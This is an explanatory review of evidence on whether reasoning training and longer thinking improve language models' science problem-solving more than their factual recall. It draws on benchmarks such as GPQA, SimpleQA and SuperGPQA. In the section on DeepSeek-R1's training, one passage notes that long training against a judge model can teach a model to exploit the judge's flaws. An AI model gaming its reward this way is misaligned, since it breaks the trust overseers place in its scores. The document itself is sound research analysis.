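# Do reasoning training and longer thinking help AI models more with science problems than with science facts?

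## Recall, reasoning and the two ways of spending more computation

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the process it learns facts, which are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, as distinct from facts that the model looks up or finds in the prompt. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained further, by trial and error, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Such models are now called reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question, and it beat the older GPT-4o on most science and mathematics tests.

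Answering a science question takes facts and reasoning steps that combine them. It is an empirical question whether reasoning training and longer thinking help mainly with the steps or also with the facts, and it is awkward to study because facts and steps are hard to separate.

### Recall-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions

A recall-heavy item is a question that takes little work to answer once a model retrieves the right stored fact. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which gene regulates dentin mineralization?", which factual recall alone can answer.

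A reasoning-heavy item is one that still needs several dependent steps when every relevant fact is available. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked solution that starts by calculating how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate gives off when it decomposes. The solver needs two facts: one mole of the compound weighs about 122.5 grams, and every two moles of it yield three moles of oxygen. Even with both facts given, the solver must divide 49 by 122.5 to get 0.4 moles, then multiply by three halves to get 0.6 moles of oxygen. An error in the division would carry through to every later step.

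Most real questions fall somewhere between pure recall and pure reasoning. Thapa and colleagues count as reasoning a question that asks for the likely diagnosis in a newborn with bluish skin, too little blood in the lungs and a heart of normal size. A student works through the heart defects that could produce these signs, but a children's cardiologist may simply recognise the condition, so whether the question tests reasoning or recall depends partly on who is answering. When Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions of 11 biomedical tests, it labelled only 32.8% of them reasoning-heavy. The classifier matched existing expert labels on 81% of a held-out sample, compared with 79% for a medical expert who labelled the same sample and 72% for a crude rule based only on word count. Labelling errors of this size can hide much of the difference between the two groups. If a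 fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, a true ten-point difference in gains will show up as six.

Li and colleagues instead ran o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models, at low and high thinking settings, and kept the questions that a model got wrong at the low setting and right at the high one. That left 1,260 of 15,567 questions. People who read a sample of the failures attributed 90% of them to too little reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But this selection makes it hard to test whether longer thinking favours reasoning, because it keeps only questions on which longer thinking helped. If longer thinking also helps models recall stored facts, the set will include some recall-heavy questions.

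A wrong answer to a fact question can come from a failure of encoding or a failure of recall, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates by experiment. Encoding is whether the model's weights hold the fact. The researchers test it by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear, and checking whether it supplies the answer, without thinking, in more than half of its gradable tries. Recall is whether the model can produce the fact when asked without that passage. To show recall, it has to pass four questions about the same fact, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). Both tests are closed-book, meaning the model has no search, documents or tools. More thinking cannot supply a fact that the model never stored, but it might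 well help with one that is stored but hard to recall.

### How a model learns to reason

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for what it produces, instead of giving it examples to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, start from an ordinary language model and a stock of questions with known answers, and then repeat a short cycle:

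1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to the same question, each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
2. A simple program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (There is also a reward for laying out the response in the required format.) Nobody grades the chain of thought.
3. The algorithm scores each solution against its group: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
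4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in the above-average solutions more likely and those in the others less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast.

After 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, the first model trained this way scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, up from 15.6%. Its chains of thought grew much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer chains contained more checking and backtracking and more often ended in a right answer.

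One property of this arithmetic bears directly on facts. When all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and accuracy gives the update no direction. A model that never once comes up with the right gene therefore gets no push towards it. What the method does well is to make more frequent something that the model already does some of the time. (Multiple choice is a partial exception, since a lucky guess earns the reward too.)

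The cycle needs a checker that takes little computation to run and is hard to fool, which is the main reason mathematics and code dominate. A program can match a number against a reference or run code against test cases. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. For chat and writing, they had to use a second model as judge. They used it only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against such a judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's flaws. Their reasoning questions consisted of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Of the science questions, 31% were biology and only 16% were physics, so a total lack of biology in the training can't explain a weak result in biology.

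Ease of checking does not explain everything either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, expects reasoning training to keep helping most where answers are easy to verify, and found essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. But the answer to a factual question such as "Who won this prize in 2010?" is as easy to verify as a sum. Developers also favoured mathematics and code because success there impresses people and code is worth money. The mix of training tasks has since widened. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses 21 training environments, including long documents, safety and chat, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists "knowledge" as one of six rewarded domains. If a 2026 model recalls more after its reasoning training, that may be because its trainers rewarded recall.

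### Training, switching on, extending

People use "more reasoning" for three different changes, and a good deal of confusion about the evidence comes from running them together.

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, but turning thinking on does not. Many recent models have a thinking toggle, a setting that makes the same model either write a chain of thought or answer at once. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use it in *Thinking to Recall* because the model's stored knowledge is the same with thinking on or off. Extending thinking that is already on means raising a token budget or an "effort" setting, as Li and colleagues did with o3-mini and o4-mini, where the high setting cost about 5.8 times as much per question as the low one.

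Comparing GPT-4o with o1 measures the combined effect of reasoning training and longer thinking, and possibly of other improvements that OpenAI has not described. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects in Anthropic's models by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training. It compared the older model with the newer one, first with extended thinking off and then with it on, and converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. By this measure, reasoning training and thinking contributed roughly equally. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and the assumption about the two models is a guess.

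These comparisons don't fully separate the effects of training from those of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the apparent training effect comes from longer output. Switching thinking on and off in the same model can also mislead, because the model may do better with thinking on merely because it saw more training examples in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues ran a separate control for this. Effort settings can also be products of training. The *Nemotron 3 Super* team put 2% of its reinforcement learning prompts, later 1%, into a low-effort mode so that the model would learn to think briefly. Still, for questions about recall, the on/off switch is the most reliable of the three comparisons, and comparing two differently named models is the least reliable.

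### Serial and parallel computation

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Developers can increase it serially, by letting one chain of thought run longer so that later steps build on earlier ones. They can also increase it in parallel, by having the model make many independent attempts and choosing among them by majority vote or with a scoring program that picks the best of N attempts.

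Which of the two works better depends on the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested both on competition mathematics with a Google model. Easier problems tended to gain more from repeated revision of one answer, presumably because the first draft was already on the right track, while harder ones tended to gain more from fresh starts or a search over partial solutions. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), independent attempts raised the chance of at least one right answer by much more than self-revision did for the same number of tokens. The two methods can also be combined. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of problems with one long attempt each, 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. The same approach now works for agents, which are models that carry out long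 tasks with tools. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), parallel runs with self-checking raised the score on a test of command-line work from 62.7% to 71.9%.

Two measures keep these apart. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a question that the model gets right with probability p on each independent try,

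pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A question with p = 0.1 has a pass@10 of about 0.65, while a question with p = 0 has a pass@k of zero for any k. Pass@k gives a rough idea of which questions a model can answer at all, so Gekhman and colleagues use it, with k up to 100, to test whether thinking lets a model recall facts it otherwise couldn't or only makes already likely answers more likely.

Pass@k makes a model look better than it is in two situations. The first is a four-option test, where guessing alone gives a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure means little. The second is when nobody can tell which answer is right, since a right answer among a hundred is useful only to someone who can identify it. A programmer can run tests to find working code, but a model that has listed seven candidate names for a gene in a closed-book setting has no outside source to check them against.

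### The tests

Five general tests come up again and again in this literature.

- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% for experts with PhDs, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra.
- MMLU is an older multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, note, leading models already exceed 90%.
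- Humanity's Last Exam is the harder successor that Phan and colleagues built: 2,500 closed-ended questions from experts in many fields, with an emphasis on mathematics.
- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short fact questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).
- LAB-Bench covers practical biology: finding results in papers, reading figures, troubleshooting protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments.

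SimpleQA comes closest to testing pure recall. Wei and colleagues chose its questions to be hard for OpenAI's own GPT-4 models. The benchmark grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination ratio is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 29% right, but it declined a third of the questions and got 36% wrong. Longer thinking could change either accuracy or the hallucination ratio without changing the other, so a study that reports only accuracy could miss a change in how often a model answers incorrectly.

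Several of these tests have little room left to measure improvement. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page marks the test as archived because scores have saturated. Parts of LAB-Bench are in a similar state, and its makers have replaced it with a test that drops most of the multiple choice and requires models to find sources and files themselves. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, measured scores 26 to 46 points lower on the new test.

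### The claim, weak and strong

The idea that extra thinking should help reasoning more than recall is older than o1. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for their experiments because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is drawing inferences from it. They did not test this assumption on fact questions.

The weak form of the claim is that reasoning training and longer thinking bring larger gains on reasoning-heavy questions than on recall-heavy ones. The strong form adds that recall hardly improves at all. Evidence that longer thinking improves recall by a fair amount would refute the strong form, but the weak form would still hold if reasoning improved more.

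Which of two gains is larger depends on how they are measured. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% is twice as large in percentage points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but it removes only a quarter of the errors, while the rise from 90% to 95% removes half. The log-odds gain, which is the change in ln(p/(1−p)) as accuracy p rises, makes such cases more comparable. It is 0.44 for the first rise and 0.75 for the second. It does not correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests or for errors in the answer key, which both distort scores near the ends of the scale.

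*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a study of 14 reasoning models on closed-book fact questions, comes closest to defending the strong form. More thinking did not reliably raise accuracy for most of the models, and in some cases it produced more hallucinations. The study also argues that thinking cannot add information about the right answer, because it only processes what a fixed model already contains. That is true, but it only rules out gains on facts that the model never encoded. Thinking could still help with facts that the model holds but fails to produce, and Gekhman and colleagues have since found that turning thinking on does help with these. The two findings may also conflict less than they appear to, since extending thinking is a different change from turning it on, and recall could respond to only one of them.

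This matters to forecasters of dangerous capabilities. If the gains are mainly in the reasoning steps, a model could get better at planning and troubleshooting a hazardous project without learning any new facts about the field, and a test of hazardous knowledge would miss the change. Forecasters ultimately want to predict uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Guo and colleagues themselves warned that R1's stronger reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable.

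## Scores of reasoning models against earlier models, subject by subject

Much of the early evidence that reasoning models gain more on problems than on facts came from one table in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, which gave GPQA Diamond scores by subject and an MMLU score. The scores are pass@1, with o1 on its maximum thinking setting, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

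| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o scored about the same in physics and biology, while o1 scored 24 points higher in physics than in biology. The natural explanation is that physics questions require chains of calculation, which o1 had been trained to carry out, while biology questions and MMLU mostly test factual knowledge.

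The log-odds gains adjust for the different starting scores. In physics, GPT-4o's odds of a right answer were 0.595/0.405, or about 1.5 to 1, and o1's were 0.928/0.072, or about 12.9 to 1. The odds grew by a factor of 8.8, which has a natural logarithm of 2.17. The factor is 2.7 in chemistry, 1.4 in biology and 1.35 on MMLU. MMLU's gain looks negligible in points but is about as large as biology's in log-odds. Chemistry's gain is three quarters of the physics gain in points but less than half of it in log-odds. The order of the four is the same on both measures, with physics well ahead.

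The order also holds after correcting for guessing. If a model picks at random among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, removing the lucky guesses gives log-odds gains of 2.40 in physics, 1.49 in chemistry, 0.41 in biology and 0.31 on MMLU. The correction changes the chemistry gain most because GPT-4o scored 40% there, not far above the 25% expected from chance.

### Nineteen biology questions

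GPQA Diamond has 86 physics questions, 93 chemistry questions and only 19 biology questions (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*). Each biology question is therefore worth 5.3 points of the biology score, so o1's gain of 7.6 points amounts to about one and a half questions.

OpenAI also published majority-vote scores, which correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. From GPT-4o to o1, the number of correct answers rose from 59 to 81 in physics, from 40 to 61 in chemistry, and from 12 to 13 in biology. The earlier o1-preview answered 14 biology questions correctly.

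We can estimate the sampling error by treating the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. For a score p on n questions, the log-odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1−p)). Adding the variances for GPT-4o and o1 gives the biology gain of 0.34 a standard error of 0.69 and a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 1.7. That interval includes chemistry's gain of 1.00 but not physics' gain of 2.17. The gap between the physics and biology gains is 2.2 times its standard error. The true errors are probably somewhat smaller, because this calculation treats the two models' scores as independent although both models answered the same questions. The table is therefore decent evidence that o1 gained more in physics than in biology, but hardly any evidence on whether it gained more in chemistry than in biology. It is also far too limited to support conclusions about hazardous biology, which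 developers test separately.

MMLU has thousands of questions, so sampling error is a minor concern, but differences between versions of a model matter more. From o1-preview to o1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 44.6% to 74.4%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 92.3% to 90.8%. This fits the claim that reasoning gains are selective, although MMLU scores were already near the ceiling.

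Balachandran and colleagues tested five reasoning models from four companies, and all five scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology, even though they wrote more tokens on chemistry problems. The researchers suggest that many physics questions need several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction. The pattern OpenAI found is therefore not unique to o1. However, the sample is still small, because both tests used the same 198 questions. The comparison also covers accuracy levels rather than gains from reasoning training, and GPT-4o, without that training, already scored 19 points lower in chemistry than in physics.

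Their second conclusion looks weaker. When they let GPT-4o answer each GPQA question five times and counted it right if any answer was right, it came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. They infer that an ordinary model very often produces a good line of reasoning and only lacks a way to pick it out. But on a four-option test, five blind guesses include the right letter 76% of the time, and the best reasoning models scored 76% to 78%, so a model could match them this way without reasoning.

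### Models that share a base

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways other than reasoning training. GPT-4o improved through ordinary updates, and Vals AI measured 50.3% on GPQA Diamond for the May 2024 version and 53.8% for the November version. Anthropic's curves by subject for Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoid this problem because they vary only how long one model thinks, but they don't show the effect of training.

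DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison of training because the company built V3, an ordinary chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, on the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both models on science problems and fact tests. The table also includes the scores DeepSeek lists for GPT-4o and a December 2024 release of o1.

| Test | V3 → R1 | Log-odds gain | GPT-4o → o1 | Log-odds gain |
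|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% → 79.8% | 1.81 | 9.3% → 79.2% | 3.61 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% → 71.5% | 0.55 | 49.9% → 75.7% | 1.14 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% → 30.1% | 0.26 | 38.2% → 47.0% | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 88.5% → 90.8% | 0.25 | 87.2% → 91.8% | 0.50 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% → 63.7% | −0.19 | – | – |

In both pairs of models, the GPQA gain is two to three times the SimpleQA gain, and the gain in contest mathematics is even larger. This supports the claim that reasoning training helps more with problems than with facts. The scores do not fit well with the stronger claim that recall hardly improves. R1 gained 5.2 points on SimpleQA, which is about 225 more correct answers and several times the sampling error, and o1 gained 8.8 points.

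The fact-test scores are unstable, though. SimpleQA accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 30.3% across the five checkpoints of the R1 recipe that DeepSeek reports, a spread more than twice the gain from V3 to R1. On Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test, the score fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in the last training stage, when DeepSeek began rewarding helpful and harmless responses. R1 may have declined more questions on this test after that stage, which would lower its accuracy even if it had lost no knowledge.

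Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier R1-type model, so V3 had already learned some reasoning habits. The gain from V3 to R1 therefore probably understates the effect of reasoning training on reasoning-heavy tests, which may be one reason R1's GPQA gain is only half of o1's.

Faulty answer keys distort the MMLU row. MMLU-Redux is a set of 5,700 MMLU questions whose answers human annotators have rechecked. V3 scored 89.1% on this set and R1 scored 92.9%, a log-odds gain of 0.47, compared with 0.25 on MMLU. Some of that difference may come from the somewhat different mix of subjects, but when scores are near the ceiling, a few wrong keys can hide much of an improvement. OpenAI's MMLU gain of 0.30 is probably too low for the same reason.

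DeepSeek also compared R1 with V3 by category. On MMLU, R1 gained most in science, technology and mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, it improved in every category, and mathematics and physics were among those with the largest gains. The gains in social sciences and humanities surprised the researchers, who guessed that a long chain of thought helped the model understand the question. It could equally have helped the model recall the answer, and scores by category are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

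### The gain expressed as training compute

A model can also get better at science through longer training on more text, called pre-training, which teaches it facts as well as skills. Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training would have produced the same improvement as o1's reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training computation to test score for older models from one family. It then found the amount of computation at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the amount GPT-4o had used.

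On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training compute to match o1, while the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20%. Across several pairs of models and the three tests with enough data (GPQA, MATH level 5 and a mock AIME), estimates of this gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget had a gain four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA.

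The method has other weaknesses besides the doubtful pairing of models. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. The fitted curve also ignores improvements in pre-training methods from one model to the next, and Epoch AI thinks this omission could make the estimate too low.

Epoch AI's estimate means that o1 scores as high on GPQA as a model with nine times the pre-training. That much extra pre-training would normally teach a model many new facts, but the estimate does not show whether o1 knows as many. Epoch AI made no such estimate for a closed-book fact test.

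Epoch AI also made a rougher comparison on other benchmarks by averaging the scores of reasoning models and of their ordinary counterparts. Most benchmarks showed a gain of more than five points. A creative-writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, showed almost none. GeoBench draws on stored knowledge of places, but it also requires the model to interpret an image, so its result doesn't clearly support the claim about recall. Epoch AI suspects that interpreting the image was part of the obstacle, although reasoning models did clearly better on another test that involves images. The creative-writing test measures neither recall nor problem-solving in the sense used here, so no single explanation fits the pattern across benchmarks well.

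### Subject as a stand-in for recall

All the comparisons by subject use physics to represent reasoning and biology to represent recall, but individual questions often don't fit this division. Vals AI publishes worked examples that it shows to models before some GPQA runs. In one biology example, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele, and the solver has to find the share of healthy carriers. The square root of 1/400 gives an allele frequency of 1/20, and 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 gives 38/400. In a chemistry example, a chemist complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The solver needs to know that chemists say this when substances travel equally far in chromatography, and then needs only one short inference to conclude that the compounds have similar polarities.

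*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) allows a better check because it is much larger, with 26,529 graduate-level questions that have about ten options each. It also reports what share of the questions in each discipline requires calculation. Its results include R1-Zero, a model related to R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers.

| Discipline | Questions with calculation | V3 | R1 | R1-Zero | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | o1 |
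|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66% | 48.3% | 63.7% | 59.9% | 40.7% | 61.8% |
| Medicine | 3% | 46.1% | 59.9% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 62.3% |
| History | 1% | 47.2% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 61.0% |

From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose 21 points in science, 10 in medicine and 8 in history, the usual pattern of a larger gain in science. From V3 to R1, the gains in science and medicine were much closer, at 15.4 and 13.8 points. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the two gains could well be equal. The gain in history was still smaller, at 8 points. R1-Zero gained 11.6 points over V3 in science, 14.6 in medicine and 11.4 in history, although its reinforcement learning apparently included no history.

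The gains in medicine and history don't show that the models recall more facts. A question can need several steps without needing arithmetic, as a diagnosis does, and a model that can't remember the answer can reason about the ten options it is given. Still, a strong version of the claim based on subjects is inconsistent with these scores. Some of the large gap in OpenAI's table came from the small biology sample, and some may be specific to the way OpenAI trained its models.

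Du and colleagues prefer to divide the questions by difficulty. R1 beat V3 by 8 points on the easy questions, 13.5 on the middle ones and 23 on the hard ones. They interpret the hard group as a test of reasoning and the other two as closer to tests of factual knowledge. That interpretation is doubtful because the annotators judged difficulty partly by how often existing models got a question right, so the hard group contains many questions that ordinary chat models had already failed. A new kind of model was likely to gain most there, whatever the reason for those failures. A better analysis would label each question as recall-heavy or reasoning-heavy and compare the gains. This could be done with the data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* page, which shows whether each of 49 models got each question right.

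Small reasoning models can evidently be good at science problems while recalling far fewer facts than larger models with weaker reasoning. In DeepSeek's tables, o1-mini got 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, ten points more than GPT-4o, but only 7.0% on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o got 38.2%. On SuperGPQA, o3-mini on its high setting nearly matched o1 in science (61.7% against 61.8%) but scored 24 points lower in history. Part of the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA may be due to format, since only GPQA lists the right answer among its options. But SuperGPQA uses the same format for science and history, and the contrast still appears there.

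### After GPQA

The best models now get nearly every GPQA Diamond question right, so the benchmark can no longer show whether they do better in some subjects than in others. On Vals AI's final leaderboard, from September 2026, 26 models scored above 90%, and the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 95.45%, or nine wrong answers. A model with 95% accuracy in every subject would miss about four physics questions and one biology question, so a single careless error or mistake in the answer key in biology would create a gap of five points between subjects.

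At least a few of GPQA Diamond's answer keys are doubtful. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examines three questions by hand, citing independent evidence that one has the wrong key and calling another ambiguous. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to find questions on which strong models agree with one another against the key, and flags six of 165 questions. These may not be errors, since GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting. But the best models miss only about ten questions, so it matters if two or three of those are faulty.

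If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only nine questions, it answered at least 103 of the 112 chemistry and biology questions correctly, or 92%. o1 averaged about 65% on the same questions, so later models overcame whatever held it back in those subjects. They had both better pre-training and more reasoning training, and we can't tell from the scores which of these produced the improvement.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience as a replacement for GPQA, because scores on GPQA had risen from 39% for GPT-4 in November 2023 to 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. FrontierScience has two public parts. The Olympiad part has 100 short-answer problems written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. The Research part has 60 open-ended tasks written by working scientists, each meant to take a researcher at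 least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades the Research tasks using a scoring guide that awards up to ten points for specific steps and results, and seven points count as success.

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that more thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the Research part. These are log-odds gains of 0.48 and 0.42. However, o3 did slightly worse on the Research part at high reasoning effort than at medium.

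Physics no longer stood out. Models did best in chemistry, then physics, then biology on the Olympiad part, and did worst in physics on the Research part. Wang and colleagues describe the subjects as comparable. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the question writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or reworked those that the models handled well. If writers in every subject revise their questions until a model fails, the questions will be about equally hard across subjects, even if models are much better at ordinary physics than at ordinary biology. The Research part also has only 20 questions per subject, hardly more than the biology sample in GPQA.

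Unlike a fact quiz, the biology problems require inference as well as knowledge. In one example, a gene's RNA comes out shorter than expected when cells receive one drug, and returns mostly to full length when they also receive a second. The task is to identify what controls the splicing. A solver has to know that the first drug slows the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA and that the second tends to speed it up, and then infer that copying speed is the cause. Wang and colleagues found that failures on the test included errors of logic and calculation, as well as factual mistakes and a poor grasp of niche concepts.

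How subjects rank seems to depend heavily on a test's format. *ScienceArena* (2026) uses recent olympiad papers in physics, chemistry and biology, with their original figures and marking schemes. Top models scored high enough to win medals at several international olympiads, but chemistry, the best subject in FrontierScience, remained a weak point. Medallists who reviewed the answers often traced failures to misreading figures, drawing structures wrongly or losing track of a long problem, rather than to missing terminology. FrontierScience is text-only, so models never have to read a diagram.

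Newer tests give models whole pieces of research to do. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) classes FrontierScience as a test whose makers already know the answers, and sets models open problems instead. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. None of 26 model configurations passed more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%), although physics scores in OpenAI's 2024 table had looked close to the maximum. The reviewers attributed the failures mainly to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than to gaps in physics knowledge. But the agents could search the literature, so the result shows little about what they can recall unaided.

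Training in a particular field still improves scores. On the materials-science problems of *FrontierMat* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, and a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 36.7%. After extra training on materials science, the small model scored 55.4%, a difference from GPT-6 Astra that is within the margin of error. General reasoning ability had not replaced knowledge of the field, or at least practice in it, since such training can teach methods as well as facts.

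## Science problems when the same model thinks longer

A model has the same stored facts whether it thinks briefly or at length, whereas further training may add new ones. If longer thinking raises its score on a closed-book test, the model has therefore made better use of what it had already learned. It may have calculated more carefully, recalled a fact it had missed, or ruled out a wrong option.

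The comparison is also statistically stronger because both runs cover the same questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at a low and at a high thinking setting, and ten answers change from wrong to right while two change from right to wrong. The 88 unchanged answers don't affect the difference. If longer thinking had no effect, a split of at least ten to two in its favour would occur only about 2% of the time. Two different models usually differ on many more questions in both directions, so the same net gain of eight questions is weaker evidence.

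Comparing the same model at different lengths of thinking doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. Most of the studies also compare long thinking with short thinking rather than with none, so they leave out the benefit of short thinking over none.

### Chain of thought before reasoning models

Before o1, researchers usually got a chain of thought by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the prompt. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined where this helped, using 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets with and without the instruction. In the published comparisons, the average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding a path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

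MMLU mixes subjects, so its questions were split by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Those with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the total gain.

A further experiment suggests why. A model turned a word problem into a short program, then either stated the result at once, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, most of the improvement over a direct answer came from working through the program rather than from having it. The interpreter usually did better still. Chain of thought helped these models mainly by letting them carry out calculations and keep track of them.

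The study is much weaker evidence about recall. Its category for encyclopaedic knowledge consists mostly of open-book tasks, where the model can consult a source text. The equals-sign rule also depends partly on the model's response, and a model tends to write an equation when it has found something to calculate. One exception was StrategyQA, which has questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop. On it, 10 of the 14 models improved significantly. Answering takes no arithmetic, but the model has to recall two facts and compare them.

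None of this shows how models behave after reinforcement learning has taught them to use long chains of thought. Sprague and colleagues concluded that wider gains would need something beyond prompting, such as models trained more heavily to reason this way.

### Molecules written as text

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested such models on ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules. The questions use SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Some tasks are elementary, such as counting carbon atoms or finding the shortest path between two atoms. Others require the model to give a molecule's systematic name, predict the product of a reaction, or work out a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. The models had no chemistry software.

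At their highest settings, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 answered 50% to 57% of the questions correctly, while models answering without reasoning got 3% to 7%. Because these are different models, the gap may partly reflect differences other than reasoning. Answer format also affected the scores. R1's score rose from 24% to 50% when the researchers used a more forgiving program to extract its answers.

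The runs that hold the model fixed are more informative, and they also show large gains:

| Task | o3-mini, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming drug-like molecules | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| Naming six groups attached to a benzene ring | about 33% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 36% | 51% | 56% |

When thinking increased from low to high, the log-odds of success rose by 1.30 in naming drug-like molecules and by 0.82 in predicting reactions. Runcie and colleagues also varied Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Its success rate in working out small molecules from their spectra ranged from 33% to 94%, depending on the budget.

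Gemini's overall score flattened at the three highest budgets, but the model had stopped using the extra tokens, so the plateau doesn't show that further thinking had stopped helping. The model also exceeded its budget at lower settings, averaging about 12,000 tokens when the limit was 8,192. A budget is therefore only a loose control on how long a model thinks. Over its three settings, o3-mini showed no plateau.

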